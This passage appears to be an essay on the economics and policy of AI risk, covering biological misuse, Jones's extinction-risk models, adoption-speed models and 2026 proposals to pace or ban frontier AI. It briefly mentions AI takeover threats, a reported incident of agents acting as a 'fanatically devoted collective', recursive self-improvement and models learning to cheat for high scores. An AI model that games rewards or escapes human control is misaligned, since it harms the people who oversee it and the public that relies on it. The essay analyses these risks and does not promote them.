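A biological attack is a more plausible way for misuse of AI to cause mass death. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may make dangerous information easier to obtain, but they argue that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can intervene at those points without restricting AI, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI.

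Physical bottlenecks are therefore reassuring here, though not for cyberattacks. If AI can't speed up laboratory work much for a drug company, it probably can't for a terrorist either. This reassurance is limited because a drug company has to produce safe medicine reliably and at a profit, while a terrorist may only need to succeed once. The bottlenecks would also be less reassuring if AI became good at teaching practical skills.

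Recovering from a biological attack would be much harder than recovering from a cyberattack. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered. Yudkowsky's explanation of why AI would barely raise GDP applies here too, because designing a vaccine faster saves little time if those later steps remain slow. Prevention therefore matters more for biological attacks. Delaying access to dangerous abilities also matters more, provided that governments use the time to set up screening.

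### Which arguments survive if the economic effect stays small

The economic-insignificance view could turn out to be right for several reasons, and they have different implications for ruin.

| Why AI adds little to output | Ruin through replaced labour | Ruin through misuse | Ruin through loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stops improving | Very unlikely | Limited to what today's models can do | Very unlikely |
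| AI remains too unreliable for most firms | Very unlikely | Still possible | Less likely |
| Firms adopt AI slowly | Delayed | Still possible, and defences may also be slow | Still possible |
| A few tasks that AI can't do limit total output | Less likely | Still possible | Still possible |

Unreliability affects firms and attackers differently. A firm can't use an agent that gets every tenth invoice wrong unless somebody checks its work. But an attacker who gets into one network out of ten has succeeded, and may have lost little from the nine failures. Unreliability would make it harder for an AI to take over, because a takeover requires a long series of successful steps, and early failures would warn people. These points apply if Acemoglu is right that training produces fragile, "distorted" intelligence.

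AI has clearly not stopped improving, so slow adoption and bottlenecks are now the more credible reasons to expect a small economic effect. Neither would prevent misuse or loss of control. A coup would require the army to adopt AI, but not most businesses. The arguments for these dangers still need separate support, because low growth doesn't make it more likely that training gives AI the wrong goals or that an attacker can obtain a weapon.

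Small economic effects could still reduce the danger indirectly. If AI earns too little, investors may stop paying for larger models, which would slow the progress that Christiano and Yudkowsky fear. Investors haven't stopped yet because they expect future profits, and they could keep paying until someone had already built a dangerous model. Slow adoption would also leave fewer automated factories, vehicles and weapons for a rogue AI to take over, though it could still try to hack those that exist.

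## Whether a vast transformation would have to go badly, and how fast to let it come

Electricity and vaccines changed how nearly everyone lives without causing disaster, so AI could be transformative without being ruinous. For AI to be ruinous, people would also have to lose control of it, lose their bargaining power to it, or use it as a weapon. Those who expect a large and good transformation think people can prevent all three.

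### The case for large and good

Dario Amodei makes this case while also warning of the dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, greatly speed up economic growth and revive democracy. His father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. About 60 million people die each year, so if Amodei is right, every year of delay means deaths that could have been prevented. His timetable is hard to reconcile with the 10 to 15 years a new drug usually takes to get from discovery to approval, but the cures would still save a great many lives if they took 25 years.

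A much richer society could also afford to repair the damage that AI does. If output rose tenfold, a 10% tax would raise as much as the whole economy produces today. Chen argues that after such growth, even very wasteful government transfers could compensate the people AI had displaced. But the owners of AI would have to pay for this, either voluntarily or because governments made them. Growiec and colleagues expect a small group to receive most of the gains if governments do nothing. In Chen's main example, total consumption rises by 50% but the typical household's share halves, so that household consumes 25% less. In Chen's model, a household that can't insure against this loss may rationally want to block AI even if AI would benefit society overall. This result holds only when there is no risk of extinction.

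Optimists can also point out that societies have usually dealt with the harms of new technology as they appeared. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* gives the example of Thomas Midgley, who invented leaded petrol, which poisoned people, and the refrigerant Freon, which damaged the ozone layer. Governments eventually banned both. The article accepts that a pause in AI development may be wise, but argues that justifying one takes more than speculation, because a pause delays the benefits. But it also cites Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that technologies have usually done more harm than good.

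Amodei's most important argument, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is that the chance of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully companies train their models and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice, which treats that chance as fixed. He adds that well-built AI would be among the best defences against badly built AI. He thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

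In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this with hardly any argument. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. More careful companies would probably have avoided several of the incidents of 2026, but this is weak evidence that care would be enough with AI far more capable than the people supervising it.

### Why speed itself may be the danger

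Societies did adapt to leaded petrol, but it took them a century. It went on sale in the 1920s, and the last country to stop selling it for cars did so in 2021. In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. Meanwhile, AI has gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

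To correct a mistake, people have to notice the harm, agree on its cause, pass a law and enforce it. Suppose this takes six years. People could then correct course about ten times if a technology took 60 years to transform society, but only once if it took six. The same technology could therefore turn out well if the transformation took two generations and badly if it took a few years.

Speed does little damage when people can easily reverse their mistakes. AI could also help officials spot problems and draft rules, although it can't do much to make voters decide faster. So the argument from speed is strongest for harms that people can't undo, and extinction is the extreme case.

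### How much risk a large gain can justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asks when a society should accept some risk of extinction in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year while people use it, but each year of use carries a 1% or 2% chance of killing everyone. He calls these illustrative risks "completely made up". Society decides how many years to run the AI, and if people survive, they keep their higher consumption for good.

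Jones compares extra consumption with lost life by valuing a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption, based on estimates of what Americans will pay to avoid a risk of death. Running the AI for a year at a 2% risk then costs 2% × 6 = 12% of a year's consumption and gains only 10%, so society should never start. At a 1% risk the cost is only 6%, so society should run it. But a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption as people get richer, and once it is worth ten times a year's consumption, the cost at a 1% risk reaches 10% and society should stop.

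How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number for *risk aversion*. At 1, which gives *logarithmic utility*, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. At 2 or 3, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being stays below a fixed limit however much consumption grows.

A single gamble makes the difference clear. Let being alive be worth 6 units at today's consumption and being dead 0. If the gamble succeeds, everyone consumes ten times as much, and if it fails, everyone dies. The largest acceptable risk *p* is the one that makes the gamble worth exactly as much as staying put:

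> (1 − *p*) × value of life after success = 6

| Risk aversion | Value of life at consumption *c* (today *c* = 1) | Value after a tenfold rise | Largest acceptable risk | Largest acceptable risk for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 + ln *c* | 8.30 | 28% | anything below 100% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/*c* | 6.90 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) | 6.495 | 8% | 8% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies only slightly more danger than a tenfold rise in wealth, because people are already close to the most well-being that wealth can bring. At a risk aversion of 1, a society should accept almost certain extinction for a small chance of infinite consumption. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, and much of economics uses values above 1.

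The gap is even wider in his model with yearly risks. At a 1% yearly risk and logarithmic utility, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times as rich and carry a one in three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk has reached 4%.

People would also disagree about the gamble because some are poorer than others. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who lives on half the average American consumption should accept a 26% risk for a tenfold rise, while someone who lives on twice the average should accept only 6%. The leaders and investors who make these decisions are mostly rich, so if they knew the risks and weighed only their own interests, they would be more cautious than many of the people they affect. But they may also expect a much larger share of the gains.

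Christiano's estimate for development at full speed, "something like a coin flip", is well above every limit in the table for a tenfold rise. The two aren't strictly comparable, since an AI takeover might not kill everyone. But anyone who accepts his estimate would need a much better reason than wealth to go ahead at that speed.

### Longer lives and future generations

Longer life could be a better reason than higher consumption to accept the risk. In a second version of his model, Jones treats extinction as a single risk at the moment people adopt AI. With growth of 10% a year and a risk aversion of 2, the largest acceptable risk is 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, the figure rises to 29%. With a risk aversion of 3, halving the death rate raises it from 1.9% to 26.5%. Extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption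 does, and Jones describes them as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

This is the best argument for accepting danger, and it fits Amodei's emphasis on medicine. At Jones's death rates, an extra 0.5% of the population, or about 40 million people worldwide, dies each year without such an AI. Counting only those deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. Amodei believes an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. If the risk is now 10% and two years of safety work would halve it, waiting is easily worthwhile, since the risk would fall by five percentage points and a two-year delay requires a fall of only about one.

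The simple gamble leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Jones's second version includes them, but discounts the future so heavily that well-being a century from now counts about 14% as much as well-being today. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones concedes that many people would disagree. If a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could still have descendants, but extinction would prevent every later generation. People who care about this difference would accept much less risk.

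Jones shows that this objection can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings wealth but not longer lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as future people count for more. If it also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. Jones gets the second result by holding the birth rate constant, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. With a fixed number of births per year instead, doubling the lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50%.

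Both figures are based on a choice between taking the gamble now and never taking it. People who care most about distant generations have the most reason to wait, since a few decades of shorter lives are a small loss compared with thousands of years of longer ones. Jones leaves delay out of his model, but says it may be best to wait while safety work can still lower the risk.

### When the expected gain is small

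Suppose Acemoglu is right that AI will raise output by only 1.5%, consumption rises by the same percentage, and life expectancy doesn't change. The largest acceptable risk in the simple gamble is then about 0.25% at all three levels of risk aversion. Someone who expects little from AI should therefore tolerate far less risk than someone who expects a tenfold gain.

Slow adoption or bottlenecks could keep AI's economic effect small even if the models were extremely capable, so a sceptic can't conclude from a small effect that AI is too weak to kill anyone. If that happened, people would face most of the risk of a transformation and receive little of the wealth. They could try to get more benefit for less risk by using existing models better and waiting to build stronger ones.

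Acemoglu's 1.5% covers only one decade, so it understates what AI might eventually bring. But people who expect the large gains to come decades from now have less reason to hurry, because they lose little by taking more care in the meantime.

### Waiting to learn about harm

Economists have also studied how fast to adopt a technology that may prove dangerous. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume a 20% chance that AI will turn out to have seriously harmful uses. If it does, people find out after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using AI can't go back to their old methods. The damage in each industry is between one and five times what the industry would otherwise produce.

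In this model, each year without a disaster lowers the chance of a future one. After 20 such years, the 20% falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. Industries in which AI could do little damage should therefore adopt it early, and the most dangerous ones should wait. If AI raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, adoption on the best path takes about 40 years to reach every industry.

If AI raises growth to 3.8%, the best path to adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption here partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. The result holds only when a disaster would cost more than the technology produces. When the harm would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

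Private firms adopt AI too quickly in this model because other people bear some of the damage. A government could tax AI use, or keep AI out of the most dangerous industries until the evidence improves. Neither would do much about loss of control inside an AI company. The model assumes that people learn about the harm just by waiting. If they learn mainly by using AI, as Gans argues, they learn less by waiting.

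Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far a company may scale up its technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They prove that when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or the company's attitude to risk, no other policy guarantees a better worst-case result.

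Roughly, the proof works because the company suffers less than the public from a disaster or gains more from success, so it is more eager to go fast. If even this company chooses to go slower than the limit, its caution is good for the public too. If it wants to go faster, the limit stops it. Among policies with this guarantee, the limit is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't work out where the limit should be, who should set it, or how to enforce it.

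### Proposals to pace development

In 2026, people inside the AI companies began to ask for limits of this kind. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed a letter saying that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). In September, Amodei agreed that companies must slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet.

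Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Koh and Sanguanmoo also judge, in hindsight, that that year's pause letter was premature. Amodei says researchers can now learn a great deal from the models about what can go wrong. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, companies in democracies to agree on limits, and governments to seek a deal with authoritarian states. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, backed the plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk also endorsed it, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could keep new abilities from the public.

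On 30 November Amodei set out principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that they would let regulators stop companies from training or using models whose abilities had advanced faster than their safety. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors, though they could use it for safety work in the meantime. Amodei wants these rules to be compulsory because a single company that ignored them could endanger everyone.

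A fixed wait between generations of AI could prevent the most extreme form of recursive self-improvement, in which new generations arrive faster and faster without limit. If 90 days must pass before each generation starts work on the next, there can be at most about four a year. With a 14-day wait, the maximum would be 26.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay for itself, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company has also delayed training its next model from November to January and used the time to fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day delay to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop. He supposes that a runaway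 would take six more generations of models, in which case a 14-day delay for each would add 12 weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement would probably also be needed. He wants an immediate pause in AI research to allow time for negotiations. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

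OpenAI made its own proposal on the day Amodei published his principles. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI suggests using *perplexity* as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing the next word from ten equally likely options, and lower perplexity means better prediction. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has published this measure for its base models over time.

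In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan replies that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He adds that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This is a serious objection because reinforcement learning is the training stage where models learn to cheat for high scores.

### Proposals to ban superintelligence

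Some politicians want to stop the most dangerous AI rather than slow it down. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar's answer to Amodei's principles: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control."

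With a ban, nobody has to work out how many days of waiting are enough. But a ban has to define what it forbids, which is hard because AI already surpasses nearly everyone at mathematics and much programming. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) objects that the bill would make existing systems illegal. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress. That would also be hard to define, because AI already does a growing share of the research at companies like Anthropic.

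Amodei considers any halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and everyone would lose its benefits. The loss of benefits counts much more against a permanent ban than against a long pause. In Jones's framework, giving up AI forever makes sense only if the risk is above the acceptable level and no amount of work can lower it. If safety research can lower the risk, waiting is better than banning AI permanently or taking the risk now.

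The objection about rival states applies to a pause as much as to a ban. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary on Amodei's September plan, reports that President Trump refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.
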